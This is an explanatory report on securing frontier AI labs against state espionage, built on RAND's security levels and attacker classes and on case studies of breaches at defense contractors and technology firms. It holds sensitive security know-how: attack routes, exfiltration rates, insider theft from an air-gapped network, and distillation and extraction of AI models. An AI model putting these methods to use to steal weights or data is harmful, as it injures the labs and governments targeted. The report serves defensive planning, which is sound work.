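# Protecting Frontier AI Labs from State Espionage: Lessons from Defense Contractors, Security Levels and Costs

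## What an AI lab has to protect, and from whom

A frontier AI lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most advanced AI models anyone can currently build. Governments have spied on weapons makers and technology firms for decades, and these labs now hold secrets of comparable value. A foreign intelligence service might want almost anything they keep, from customer data to business plans, but two assets matter most: the trained model itself, in the form of its weights, and the know-how for training better models, which specialists call algorithmic insights.

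### Model weights

An AI model is a very long list of numbers. When someone types a question, a computer turns the text into numbers, combines them with the model's numbers through many layers of arithmetic, and turns the result back into text. Training means adjusting the model's numbers repeatedly, on thousands of specialized chips, until the answers are good. The final numbers are called the weights. They are the product of everything the lab spent on chips, data and research, and a copy works as well as the original. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US nonprofit research organization RAND that supplies much of the field's vocabulary, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models.

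The leading US labs do not publish the size of their models, but the largest openly released models give a fair idea. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, which consist of 2.8 trillion numbers called parameters. In the common format of two bytes per parameter, they would fill 5.6 terabytes. Moonshot trained the model to work with parameters rounded to half a byte, which cuts the total to about 1.4 terabytes plus some overhead. In *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, Willison (2026) put the actual download at 1.56 terabytes.

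A file this large is harder to copy unnoticed than a document, which helps the defender. But at a steady one gigabit per second, 1.56 terabytes takes only about three and a half hours to move, and links inside data centers are far faster.

To use stolen weights, a thief also needs enough computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which is how the layers fit together and the order in which the arithmetic runs. Hyperstack, a cloud provider, reports that Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more AI chips working together for its Kimi K3 model, which a state could easily obtain but a hobbyist could not. The architecture is tiny compared with the weights, and Kimi K3's model card lists the main dimensions in a table of about twenty rows. RAND considers architecture harder to keep secret than weights because many engineers need to know it, and notes that a thief might infer it from the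 structure of the weights. Neither requirement would delay a capable government for long. Once the model runs on the thief's machines, the lab can no longer monitor its use, restrict it or take it back.

### Algorithmic insights

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND report, defines an algorithmic insight as any new technique or design know-how that makes AI systems materially better or cheaper. Some insights concern training, such as a new architecture or a better way to clean data. Others improve a model after its main training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, adjusts a model toward the answers that human raters prefer. Many others make a finished model run faster or get better answers out of it.

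Between 2012 and 2023, these improvements halved the computing power language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer two years behind in technique needs about eight times as much computing power for the same result. A country short of advanced chips can therefore make up for some of the missing hardware by stealing know-how.

A lab can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but staff need its insights to do their jobs, so those are spread across source code on developers' laptops, design documents, chat messages, slides, and the memories of researchers and executives. A researcher can memorize a training trick and leave the building with it, which is impossible with a terabyte of weights. Other insights are less portable, such as a complete training pipeline, which may run to tens of thousands of lines of code. Brass-Gershovich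 and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. The attention mechanism, for example, is central to the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, yet it is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

### Theft of weights, theft of insights, and distillation

A thief who steals a model's weights can run the model immediately, and can train it further for new purposes, without doing any research. But the thief gets only one model, which loses value as better ones appear. A stolen insight is useful only to someone with the chips, data and skilled engineers to apply it, though it can then improve every model they build. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a rival who had learned of reinforcement learning from human feedback before its publication would have gained no working model, but could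 have made each of its later models much more usable. Insights also lose value, since other researchers may find or publish the same idea within weeks or years. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the techniques used to produce them.

In distillation, the copier uses the lab's model as a customer would, sends it a great many questions, and trains another model on the answers. The new model picks up abilities that show in those answers. The copier doesn't need the original weights, so a lab can suffer a distillation campaign without a break-in, as US labs have.

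In a related technique, model extraction, an attacker tries to work out the actual weights from the model's answers. Researchers have used ordinary customer access to recover one component of several OpenAI models. It is much less clear whether anyone could recover a whole frontier model, and the experts RAND consulted gave answers ranging from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible".

These threats require different defenses. Guarding the servers that hold the weights will not stop distillation, and limiting customers' queries will not stop a researcher from taking what they know to a competitor.

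### How RAND mapped the threat

RAND wanted to give labs and governments a common way to describe how secure a lab is. It interviewed 32 experts: 14 employees of frontier AI companies (eight of them in security), six government national security specialists, six people from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier labs, and two specialists in insider threats. It also reviewed academic papers, commercial security reports, government documents and press coverage, and held workshops where the experts could debate the draft scores.

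The RAND team cataloged 38 routes by which an attacker could get at model weights, in nine categories. The team included a route if it found evidence that someone had used it successfully. Without such evidence, it included a route if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several attested to real cases that had never become public. The examples below all come from this catalog, and most of the victims had nothing to do with AI.

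| Category | Routes | A real case |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. A fix had been available for over two years. |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Hackers got into Dropbox in 2012 with an employee's reused password, which had leaked from LinkedIn. |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Intruders at DigiNotar, a firm that vouched for the identity of websites, issued false certificates in 2011 and exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranians. |
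| Bypassing the security system altogether | 3 | In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data through an access token that opened more than its makers intended. |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Attackers slipped a malicious component into a prerelease version of PyTorch, a standard tool for building AI models, and took data from the infected machines. |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | The CIA used microphones in an office below an Egyptian embassy to pick up the signals a cipher machine gave off. |
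| Unauthorized physical access | 7 | Attackers posing as overnight janitors put keystroke recorders on computers at a Japanese bank in London. |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Thieves reached the financial data of 110 million customers of the retailer Target by way of a heating and air-conditioning contractor. |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Ana Montes, whom Cuba recruited through her opposition to US policy in Central America, spied inside US intelligence for well over a decade. |

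Attackers can reach the weights through any one category, so heavy spending on one does not make up for a gap in another. A lab with excellent software security can still lose its weights through a forgotten backup copy or a bribed engineer.

### Five classes of attacker

Not every attacker can use every route, so RAND defined five classes of attackers by operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. The classes differ in the people, time and money behind a single operation and in what the attackers have in place before they start. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the definitions in July 2026 and also applied them to insights.

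| Class | People and time | Budget, up to | What the attackers start with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure. An insider has far fewer resources but already has access. |
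| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people skilled in hacking, human intelligence and physical operations, a year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, the ability to intercept communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber powers | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

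The classes are cumulative, so an attacker at OC4 can do whatever one at OC3 can, including working through an insider. The budgets understate states' resources because they cover only one operation. A state spreads the cost of its tools and staff over many operations, and may already know of a software flaw that a criminal group would have to find or buy.

The experts then estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how feasible each route was for each class against an average technology company with ordinary protection. They judged eight of the 38 routes likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A company that has prepared only for criminals may have no defense against these eight.

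### Five levels of security

Each security level, SL1 to SL5, describes a system that can withstand attackers with the operational capacity of the same number. RAND generally assigned each protective measure to the lowest level whose matching attacker could use the route it blocks. Each level also includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Likely stop amateur attempts (OC1) |
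| SL2 | Likely stop most opportunistic efforts by professionals (OC2) |
| SL3 | Likely stop crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) |
| SL4 | Likely stop most standard operations by leading cyber powers (OC4) |
| SL5 | Plausibly claim to stop most top-priority operations by the top cyber powers (OC5) |

For anyone concerned with states, the distinction that matters is between SL4 and SL5. It depends partly on a country's capability, since OC4 includes many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups around the world, while OC5 includes only the most capable states. It also depends on how much a state wants the target, because the most capable states run OC4 operations too. RAND estimates that a top cyber power can run more than 100 of these a year. (A 2013 *Washington Post* report, which RAND cites, counted 231 cyber operations by US spy agencies in 2011 alone.) OC5 covers only the handful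 of operations that such a power prioritizes most, with up to ten times the people and a hundred times the money. A lab at SL4 may therefore be reasonably safe from a top power's intelligence services one year and exposed to them the next, without any change in its own defenses, because a government has made it a higher priority.

The definitions require a lab to stop only "most" operations, and the feasibility scores refer to a single operation, but a determined state can try again. If a lab stopped 95 percent of attempts, and each attempt were independent, ten attempts would have about a 40 percent chance of producing at least one success. Below SL5, the definitions say a lab can "likely" stop most operations; at SL5, they say only that someone could plausibly claim it can. RAND judged in 2024 that no organization could yet reach SL5, and that getting there would probably take help from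 the national security community.

A lab can rely quite heavily on these estimates for the lower levels, because the experts largely agreed about what the weaker attackers can do and what SL1 and SL2 should contain. They disagreed most about OC4 and OC5, the classes that matter for state espionage. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also differed widely on routes outside ordinary computer security, such as human intelligence, physical entry and the interception of stray signals from equipment. The feasibility scores are RAND's rough center of these opinions, so a single score for the strongest attackers can combine very different views.

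Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so anyone who judges the threat from public cases will underestimate it. RAND's analysis mostly assumes that the thief is a foreign state working in secret. If a lab's own government were willing to use its powers against companies on its soil, the lab's weights would be considerably harder to protect than RAND's five security levels imply.

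## How foreign states stole from defense contractors

Defense contractors are private companies that build weapons, aircraft and military software for governments. Like AI labs, they have ordinary offices, suppliers and staff turnover, and they hold things that foreign intelligence services badly want. Court files, leaked emails and government inquiries describe some of the thefts from them in detail. Most of the public cases involve China and the United States, but one of the most damaging recent ones involves a Russian buyer.

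### Intrusion over the network

*China Cyberspies Outwit U.S. Stealing Military Secrets* (Riley and Elgin, 2013) gives the fullest account of a break-in, reconstructed from hundreds of internal emails and dozens of reports. The target was QinetiQ North America, the US arm of a British company, which made drones, military robots and satellite systems. The company first learned of the problem in December 2007, when a Naval Criminal Investigative Service agent called to say that two employees' laptops were leaking confidential data, which he had found during another investigation. He did not say who the hackers were or that they were also attacking other contractors, because that was classified.

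QinetiQ hired a forensics expert and gave him four days to investigate. He warned in his report that the company was probably not seeing the full extent of the intrusion. A few weeks later, NASA called to say that someone had tried to break into its systems from a QinetiQ computer. The company treated this and the attacks that followed as isolated incidents, while the hackers collected more than 13,000 internal passwords. In 2008, investigators also found that Russian hackers, unconnected to the Chinese group, had been stealing secrets through a secretary's computer for over two and a half years.

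The largest known loss came in 2009, when the Chinese group spent 251 days raiding at least 151 machines in QinetiQ's drone and robot division. It sent out 20 gigabytes of source code and engineering data in small packets to avoid notice. In March 2010 the hackers returned, using a network administrator's stolen password to log in through the remote access system, which required only a password. Mandiant, a US security firm, had pointed out this weakness months earlier and recommended an inexpensive fix, which QinetiQ ignored. Within four days the hackers had searched at least 14 servers and the computer of an official who kept an inventory of the company's sensitive technology.

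The cleanup also went badly. QinetiQ brought in two more security firms, which quarreled. One installed detection software on more than 1,900 computers, but it failed to load on at least a third, and employees annoyed that it slowed their computers deleted it with the IT department's approval. In June 2010 the investigators thought the network was clean. In September the FBI called to say that the company was losing data again, and the investigators found malicious software that had been there since 2009.

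Several federal agencies investigated QinetiQ, yet it kept winning government work, including a $4.7 million cybersecurity contract from the Transportation Department in 2012. William Ribich, who had run the hacked division, told Riley and Elgin that he had to weigh an uncertain risk against the growing cost of security products and consultants. He said chasing intruders could use up everything a company had, so at some point it had to move on. A lab's executives will face the same choice, since they must pay for security immediately but may never see the harm it is meant to prevent.

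The hackers who stole Boeing's C-17 files had help from Su Bin, a Chinese aviation businessman who knew the industry. Su worked with military officers in China from October 2008 to March 2014. He admitted in his plea, described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors’ Computer Systems*, that he told them by email which people, companies and technologies to target. When a hacker got into a company's computers, he sent Su a list of the files and folders, and Su chose what to steal. Su then translated some of the stolen material, and the group wrote reports for the Chinese military's General Staff on what they had obtained and its value.

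Su chose his targets well because he had spent years in the defense industry. According to the Air Force Office of Special Investigations' *Cyber espionage for the Chinese government*, he used business contacts across the industry to learn about protected technology. The group took more than 630,000 files on the C-17, a military transport aircraft, and also sought data on the F-22 and F-35 fighters. Courthouse News reported that the C-17 files totaled 65 gigabytes and that the first attack on Boeing took place in 2009. Canadian police arrested Su in July 2014, and a US judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison two years later. The Justice Department did not explain in its announcement how the hackers got into Boeing, how long they stayed inside or how they were discovered.

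Even less is public about the Navy contractor that Chinese hackers stole from in January and February 2018. Officials described the theft for The Washington Post's *China hacks Navy contractor, secures data on sub warfare*, but would not name the company. The hackers took 614 gigabytes of data: material on a secret project called Sea Dragon, signals and sensor data, information about submarines' cryptographic systems, and an electronic warfare library. Investigators blamed a provincial branch of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. How the hackers got in and how the theft was discovered have not been disclosed.

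The contractor kept all this on an unclassified network. Officials said the pieces would have counted as classified if anyone had considered them together. The same thing could happen at an AI lab, where someone might work out how the company trains its models from a hundred experiment logs that each look harmless.

The theft and other losses led the Secretary of the Navy to order an outside review. The resulting *Cybersecurity Readiness Review* (Bayer, O'Connor et al., 2019) drew on 85 interviews and 31 site visits. The Navy had relied on contractors to report their own breaches, and the reviewers concluded that this system had "demonstrably failed". They added that contractors had received too little warning of the threat.

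Such intrusions continue. In September 2025 Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls RedNovember had probably compromised at least two unnamed US defense contractors. The group mainly targeted firewalls, remote access systems and other devices at the edge of its victims' networks.

### Entry through a supplier

In 2011 attackers targeted Lockheed Martin, the largest US defense contractor, by first stealing from RSA, the security firm that made its login devices. These devices, called SecurID tokens, display a new number every minute or so. Employees type the number along with a password, so a stolen password isn't enough to log in. But each token generates its numbers from a secret value stored inside it, and anyone who has that value can compute the same numbers.

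The attackers emailed a few employees of RSA and its parent company a spreadsheet disguised as a recruitment plan. One employee opened it, and hidden code inside exploited a flaw in Adobe Flash that Adobe did not yet know about. The security company F-Secure later found a copy of the email, dated March 3. RSA's staff noticed the intruders while the attack was still under way, and on March 17 the company announced that it had lost information related to SecurID. Two weeks was very quick compared with the other cases, but by then the attackers had already taken the information they needed.

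Lockheed detected an intrusion into its network on May 21. RSA confirmed in June that the attackers had used information stolen from it in March, and offered to replace customers' tokens. RSA's parent company set aside about $66 million to deal with the aftermath. In 2012 the head of the National Security Agency told the Senate that China was responsible for the RSA theft.

Lockheed said it lost no customer, program or employee data. Steve Adegbite, one of its security directors, later explained that the intruder had entered with a business partner's valid credentials, and that the security team at first mistook the intruder for a new colleague. The intruder then started looking for data unrelated to the partner's job, which exposed the intrusion. Lockheed could still detect odd behavior by a legitimate account even though it had no control over the theft at RSA.

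### Insiders and recruitment

Dongfan Chung, an engineer who worked on the Space Shuttle for Rockwell and then for Boeing, took documents home. He had been in touch with Chinese officials since 1979, and they sent him lists of questions. Neither company stopped him in nearly three decades. The FBI came across his name while investigating another engineer, Chi Mak. When agents searched Chung's house in 2006, they found more than 250,000 pages from his employers and other companies, some of them in the crawl space. In 2009 a federal judge convicted him of acting as an agent of China and of economic espionage, in the first such case to reach trial under the Economic Espionage Act. He was later sentenced to more than 15 years in prison.

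Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, tried to recruit an engineer at GE Aviation, which makes jet engines. In 2017, using a false name, he arranged for the engineer to give a talk at a university in Nanjing and paid him $3,500 plus travel costs. Xu's requests grew more specific over the following months, but by then the FBI knew of the contact, and the engineer and GE were cooperating. When Xu asked for a list of the files on the engineer's work laptop, the FBI and GE supplied a doctored one. Xu then proposed a meeting in Europe and traveled to Belgium, where police arrested him in April 2018. A US court sentenced him to 20 years in prison in 2022, but the United States released him in a prisoner exchange two years later.

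The GE engineer was first asked to give an academic talk, a request AI researchers often receive. GE lost little because the FBI reached him before he had handed over much.

Peter Williams did far more damage without being recruited. Williams, an Australian who had worked for his country's signals intelligence agency, rose to general manager of Trenchant, a subsidiary of the contractor L3Harris. Trenchant builds hacking tools for the US government and its allies, many of which exploit flaws unknown to the software's maker. In April 2022 Williams wrote under a false name to a Russian broker that resells such tools to customers including the Russian government. He admitted stealing eight components over three years, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* (2026).

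Trenchant kept its code on an air-gapped network, which has no internet connection. Williams copied the code onto a portable hard drive at the company's offices in Washington and Sydney, according to a court document cited in Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025). At home he removed anything that pointed to him or the company and sent the rest to the buyer in encrypted form.

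In October 2024 the FBI told Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of its products. The company put Williams in charge of an investigation. The investigator under him concluded that nobody had compromised the secure network, apart from a former employee who had improperly gone online from an air-gapped device. Trenchant also fired a developer whom colleagues understood to be suspected of leaking tools. Williams kept selling, signing a $500,000 contract in June 2025 and delivering the code days before an interview with the FBI. According to Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, he told agents at that interview how an insider would most likely have carried out the theft, describing the method he had used himself. He confessed in August.

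Williams had "super user" access, which let him see everything on the secure network, including the activity logs. Trenchant paid him more than $2.25 million during the years of the thefts. His contracts with the broker promised him over $4 million, and he collected about $1.3 million of it. Prosecutors said greed drove him, though his lawyer blamed stress and exhaustion. A judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison and, as Zero Day later reported, ordered $10 million in further restitution. Prosecutors had sought $35 million, Williams's own estimate of what just two of the tools were worth.

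Recruiters have also moved online. In *China used websites to target security-clearance holders, officials say*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that US authorities seized the websites of fake consulting companies with alleged links to China. Prosecutors said the companies had persuaded US officials to sell sensitive government information. An AI researcher who takes a paid call from an unfamiliar consulting firm risks being recruited in much the same way.

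### Evidence beyond single cases

In February 2013 Mandiant published a report tracing a group it called APT1 to a Chinese military unit in Shanghai. Investigators had identified the same group, nicknamed Comment Crew, as the one that broke into QinetiQ. Mandiant counted 141 victim organizations across many industries since 2006. Defense Daily noted that 16 or 17 of them were aerospace firms, so the figures are better evidence of one group's habits than of what defense contractors in general experienced.

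APT1 stayed in a victim's network for 356 days on average, and in one case for four years and ten months. The average covers only the 91 victims for which Mandiant could work out the length of stay. For the other victims, the group was still in the network or its last activity was unknown. APT1 took 6.5 terabytes of compressed data from one organization in ten months.

US Transportation Command, which moves troops and equipment around the world, depends on civilian airlines and shipping companies. A Senate Armed Services Committee inquiry published in September 2014 found that sophisticated state-linked groups had broken into these contractors at least 20 times in the year from June 2012. The committee attributed all of these intrusions to China and found that Transportation Command knew of only two. It blamed this on gaps in what contractors had to report and poor sharing of information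 between government agencies.

The best figures on approaches to people come from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees cleared contractors, the companies approved to hold classified information. These companies must report suspicious contacts, and the agency received nearly 24,000 such reports in fiscal year 2021, according to HSToday. By 2025, according to Air University, an agency official was citing 30,000 reports a year, which his staff narrowed to 4,000 or 5,000 credible reports of enemy activity, or about one in seven.

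In its latest annual report, which DCSA (2026) summarized in January, the agency broke down the reported collection attempts by method.

| Method | Share of reported attempts |
|---|---|
| Sending résumés to cleared companies | 28% |
| Approaching experts, for instance with paid consultations | 21% |
| Exploiting business activities, such as partnerships and supplier relationships | 16% |

Email was the most common channel, and 43 percent of the incidents came from East Asia and the Pacific. DCSA interprets these figures as a significant shift from technical attacks toward human targets. That may be right, but the figures are weak evidence for it, because a trained employee can spot and report a suspicious résumé, while a skilled network intrusion goes unreported. The figures are also counts of attempts, most of which presumably fail. They do show that a lab's recruiters need counterintelligence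 training as much as its engineers do.

### Patterns a defender can use

Victims often learned of the theft from someone else. The Naval Criminal Investigative Service, NASA and the FBI all told QinetiQ, and the FBI told Trenchant. Chung's name came up in a different investigation. RSA and Lockheed caught their intruders themselves, but both had unusually strong security teams. A lab should therefore expect its first warning to be a phone call, possibly a vague one because the official cannot share classified details. It needs someone who can take that call, permission to search for longer than four days, and logs that go back at least a year, though even those would have missed the start of many of APT1's intrusions.

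Spies also often look for a list of what is available before they steal. Su Bin's hackers sent him file listings, the group inside QinetiQ raided the computer that held the technology inventory, and Xu Yanjun asked the GE engineer for a directory of his laptop. People doing legitimate work rarely need a list of everything. Labs can restrict access to such lists, raise an alarm when an account requests one, and add decoy entries that no honest user would open.

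The cases suggest how fast hackers move data when they are trying to avoid notice. The last column of this table shows how long it would take to move the weights of Kimi K3, a 1.56-terabyte open model, at the same pace.

| Theft | Amount and period | Average per day | Time to move 1.56 terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| QinetiQ, 2009 | 20 gigabytes in 251 days | 80 megabytes | 54 years |
| Navy contractor, 2018 | 614 gigabytes in about two months | 10 gigabytes | 5 months |
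| APT1's largest reported theft | 6.5 terabytes in ten months | 21 gigabytes | 10 weeks |

These rates are averages, and hackers in a hurry could go much faster. At the QinetiQ rate, stealing a large model would take too long to be feasible, but hackers could copy a lab's training code within days. At APT1's rate, an intruder who stayed for 356 days, the group's average, could have copied the model nearly five times. Limiting outgoing data can therefore make weights much harder to steal, but it can do very little to protect research ideas.

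State-backed hackers relied partly on simple methods. A military hacking unit broke into QinetiQ with a stolen password, and RSA's attackers exploited a previously unknown software flaw but still needed an employee to open an email. Basic precautions would have closed one of the QinetiQ hackers' routes, but they had others, and a unit of that size would have kept trying.

The Williams case shows that an air gap, which keeps out remote hackers, does not stop a trusted person with a portable drive. Trenchant also let Williams, who had the widest access, oversee the inquiry into the leak. A lab can avoid this by having someone outside the normal chain of command investigate, using logs that even the most senior administrators cannot edit or delete. Between them, Chung and Williams spent decades with their employers, so checks at hiring would not have been enough either.

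### The cases nobody can count

All these lessons come from thefts that somebody detected and made public, and there is no reason to think such thefts are typical. QinetiQ's story came out only because the activist group Anonymous hacked one of the security firms working for it and published the firm's emails. Without that leak, the best-documented contractor intrusion might be as obscure as the Navy one. Prosecutors can also try only people they can reach, and Su and Xu ended up in US courts because they were outside China when police arrested them.

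The public record may also overrepresent less skilled spies. Peter Mattis, a former CIA counterintelligence analyst, told The Washington Post that the Ministry of State Security's hackers were more skilled than the Chinese military's and much better at hiding their tracks. The cases with the most public detail, QinetiQ, Su Bin and APT1, all involve the military. Almost nothing is known about the one intrusion described here that investigators attributed to the ministry.

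Even the people best placed to detect state espionage say they see only a small part of it. Mandiant believed it had observed only a small fraction of APT1's spying. Bayer and colleagues wrote that the Navy and the Pentagon knew of "only a very small subset of incidents" and fully investigated even fewer. National security experts told RAND much the same about state attacks in general.

It is also unclear which way the gaps distort the numbers. Counting intruders who were still inside when Mandiant published would raise its average stay, while counting those who took what they wanted in a week and left without a trace would lower it. A company that looks harder will find more intrusions, so it can appear less secure than a careless competitor that has found none.

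Transportation Command knew of a tenth of the serious intrusions that the Senate committee found through its own inquiries. This comparison is the closest thing to a measure of how many intrusions are missed, but it covers only those that someone had noticed, and there is no count of the others.

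## How foreign states broke into technology firms

Technology firms resemble AI labs more closely than arms makers do. Their staff come from many countries and carry their work on laptops, and their engineers change the software every day while keeping the products online. Since 2009, state hackers have broken into several technology firms that spend heavily on security, and Saudi officials recruited employees at another.

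### Source code and lists of flaws

In December 2009 a Google employee in China clicked a link in an instant message that led to a malicious website, through which intruders took over the employee's computer. From there they reached the computers of a group of developers at Google's headquarters in California, and then those developers' code repository. In an attack lasting less than two days, they took the source code of Gaia, the program that checked passwords for almost all of Google's services. These details come from an anonymous source with direct knowledge of the investigation, quoted in a New York Times report that Deccan Herald also carried. The intruders seemed to know the Gaia developers' names in advance, and may have found them in Moma, an internal directory of who works on what.

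Google noticed the attack, now known as Operation Aurora, within weeks and made it public in January 2010. Google's *A new approach to China* (2010) reported that the same campaign had targeted at least 20 other large companies, and that the attackers had wanted the email of Chinese human rights activists but had seen only account details and subject lines from two accounts. Google did not disclose at the time that the intruders had also reached a database of court orders for surveillance of its users, according to a Washington Post report carried by The Japan Times (2013). Those orders could have revealed to China which of its agents the United States was watching.

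Most of the other victims never acknowledged the attack. McAfee, a security company, analyzed the malicious software. Its chief technology officer, George Kurtz, told CIO that most companies had little security around their source code and kept few logs of who had used it. He was even more worried about companies' records of unfixed flaws, which he called a "pot of gold" for an attacker.

In October 2025 F5, a US company whose equipment manages traffic for large websites and corporate networks, told investors that a state-backed group had kept long-term access to the systems where it develops its BIG-IP products. The group had taken some of the source code and information about flaws that F5 was still fixing. F5 had discovered the intrusion in August and delayed the announcement with the Justice Department's permission. It did not name the state, but Bloomberg reported that people briefed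 on the investigation blamed China. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, ordered federal agencies to install F5's updates, some of them within a week. Security firms hired by F5 found no sign that the intruders had altered its software.

AI labs keep similar lists, such as a red team's notes on how to get past the lab's defenses. These notes would save an intruder months of work, so they need at least as much protection as the code.

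### Software updates

In 2020 Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, reached thousands of organizations through one supplier, the Texas company SolarWinds. IT departments use its Orion program to monitor their networks. The intruders got into the system that assembles Orion from its source code and made it insert a back door. From March SolarWinds sent out the altered updates with its own valid digital signature, and as many as 18,000 customers installed them. The intruders ignored most of these customers and went deeper into about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies, by the White House's count.

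The intruders tested whether they could alter Orion in October 2019, and nobody exposed the operation until December 2020. The security company FireEye found the back door while investigating the theft of its own hacking tools, after its staff questioned why an employee's account had a second phone registered. Microsoft, another victim, said the intruders had viewed some of its source code.

Customers who checked the update's signature would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds later began building each release in several separate environments and comparing the results, so an intruder would have to make the same change in all of them. A lab can do the same for its own software, but for the many outside programs it runs, it has to limit what each one can access and watch for unusual behavior.

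### The stolen Microsoft key

When someone logs in to an online service, the login system issues a token, a piece of data that shows other services who the person is. The system signs each token with a secret key, and other services accept any token with a valid signature, so anyone who has the key can forge a token for another person without knowing that person's password. In May 2023 a Chinese group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began forging tokens with a key Microsoft had created in 2016. The group got into the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, and downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone.

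The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and private-sector experts, investigated the intrusion. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concludes that the intrusion was preventable and calls Microsoft's security culture "inadequate". The table lists four of Microsoft's errors and the remedies the Board found at other cloud providers or recommended itself.

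| What Microsoft did | What followed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped replacing its consumer signing keys in 2021, after replacing them by hand had led to a major outage | A key from 2016 still worked in 2023 | Google replaces keys automatically where it can |
| Accepted tokens without checking that it had issued them | Forged tokens worked like real ones | Google relies where possible on tokens that it records in a database when it issues them |
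| Signed all consumer tokens with one key, and by mistake let it work for business accounts too | One key opened essentially any mailbox in Microsoft's Exchange Online service | Oracle gives each customer a separate pair of keys |
| Kept too few logs | Microsoft could not establish how or when the group got the key | The Board advised keeping logs for as long as a key is in use and at least two years longer |

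Microsoft stopped changing its keys because changing them had interrupted the service. A lab whose customers use its models around the clock will face the same pressure to postpone security work that might cause downtime.

Microsoft investigated 46 explanations for the theft of the key, including the use of a quantum computer to break its encryption. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when a program fails. It soon realized it had no evidence of such a dump, but did not correct the announcement until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board.

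Microsoft suspects that the theft of the key is connected to an earlier intrusion. In 2020 it bought Affirmed Networks, a telecommunications software company, and gave an Affirmed engineer access to the Microsoft corporate network. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 had already compromised the engineer's device, and that in 2021 the group used it to enter the network and look for documents about login systems. Microsoft has no direct evidence that this intrusion led to the theft. Even so, a lab that buys a startup should check or replace the startup's computers before connecting them to its own network.

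The State Department discovered the 2023 intrusion before Microsoft did. Its security staff had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", for unusual access to mailboxes. The alert relied on a detailed log that Microsoft at the time supplied only to customers with a premium license, which few if any of the other victims had. Microsoft first thought the hackers had stolen passwords or taken over devices, and it took ten days to recognize that they were using forged tokens.

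An AI lab that rents computers or email from a cloud provider is exposed to that provider's mistakes. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the stolen Microsoft key could also have opened other Microsoft cloud applications. The State Department could not have prevented the theft, but it detected it by writing its own alerts instead of relying on Microsoft to do so.

### An old test account

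Microsoft announced a program of security reforms, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023. Later that month the SVR got into Microsoft's corporate email by password spraying, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts. One password worked on an old test account that did not require a second login step. The hackers then found an old test application that still had broad permissions on the corporate network. They used it to read the email of senior executives and of security and legal staff, looking at first for what Microsoft knew about them.

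Microsoft detected the intrusion on January 12, 2024, and disclosed it a week later. According to TechRepublic, the company said it had no evidence that the hackers had reached source code or AI systems. By March, however, Microsoft had found that the hackers had used information from the stolen emails to get into some source code repositories and internal systems. The hackers also kept attacking after Microsoft exposed them. SC Media's *Microsoft says Russia-backed Midnight Blizzard accessed its source code* reports that password spraying and some other parts of the attack increased as much as tenfold in February.

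An early statement that there is "no evidence" of a loss may mean only that investigators have not finished looking. A lab's board or government partners should ask which logs the investigators have checked and how far back those logs go. The case also shows that a lab needs an inventory of old accounts and applications, because staff are unlikely to be watching a test system they have forgotten.

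### Recruiting and following employees

Saudi officials recruited two employees of Twitter, the social network now called X, to get information about the kingdom's critics. Ahmad Abouammo managed relations with media figures in the Middle East, and Ali Alzabarah was an engineer who helped keep the service running. US prosecutors said that in 2015 Alzabarah looked up private data from more than 6,000 accounts, although his job did not require it. Abouammo received a luxury watch and at least $300,000.

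Western intelligence officials warned Twitter about Alzabarah in late 2015, according to The New York Times. The company questioned him and put him on leave, and he left for Saudi Arabia the next day. Abouammo stood trial alone in 2022, and a jury convicted him of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. A lab can avoid losing a suspect this way by agreeing with the FBI on when to confront an employee. Limiting engineers to the data their work requires would have helped more, because Alzabarah could then have revealed much less.

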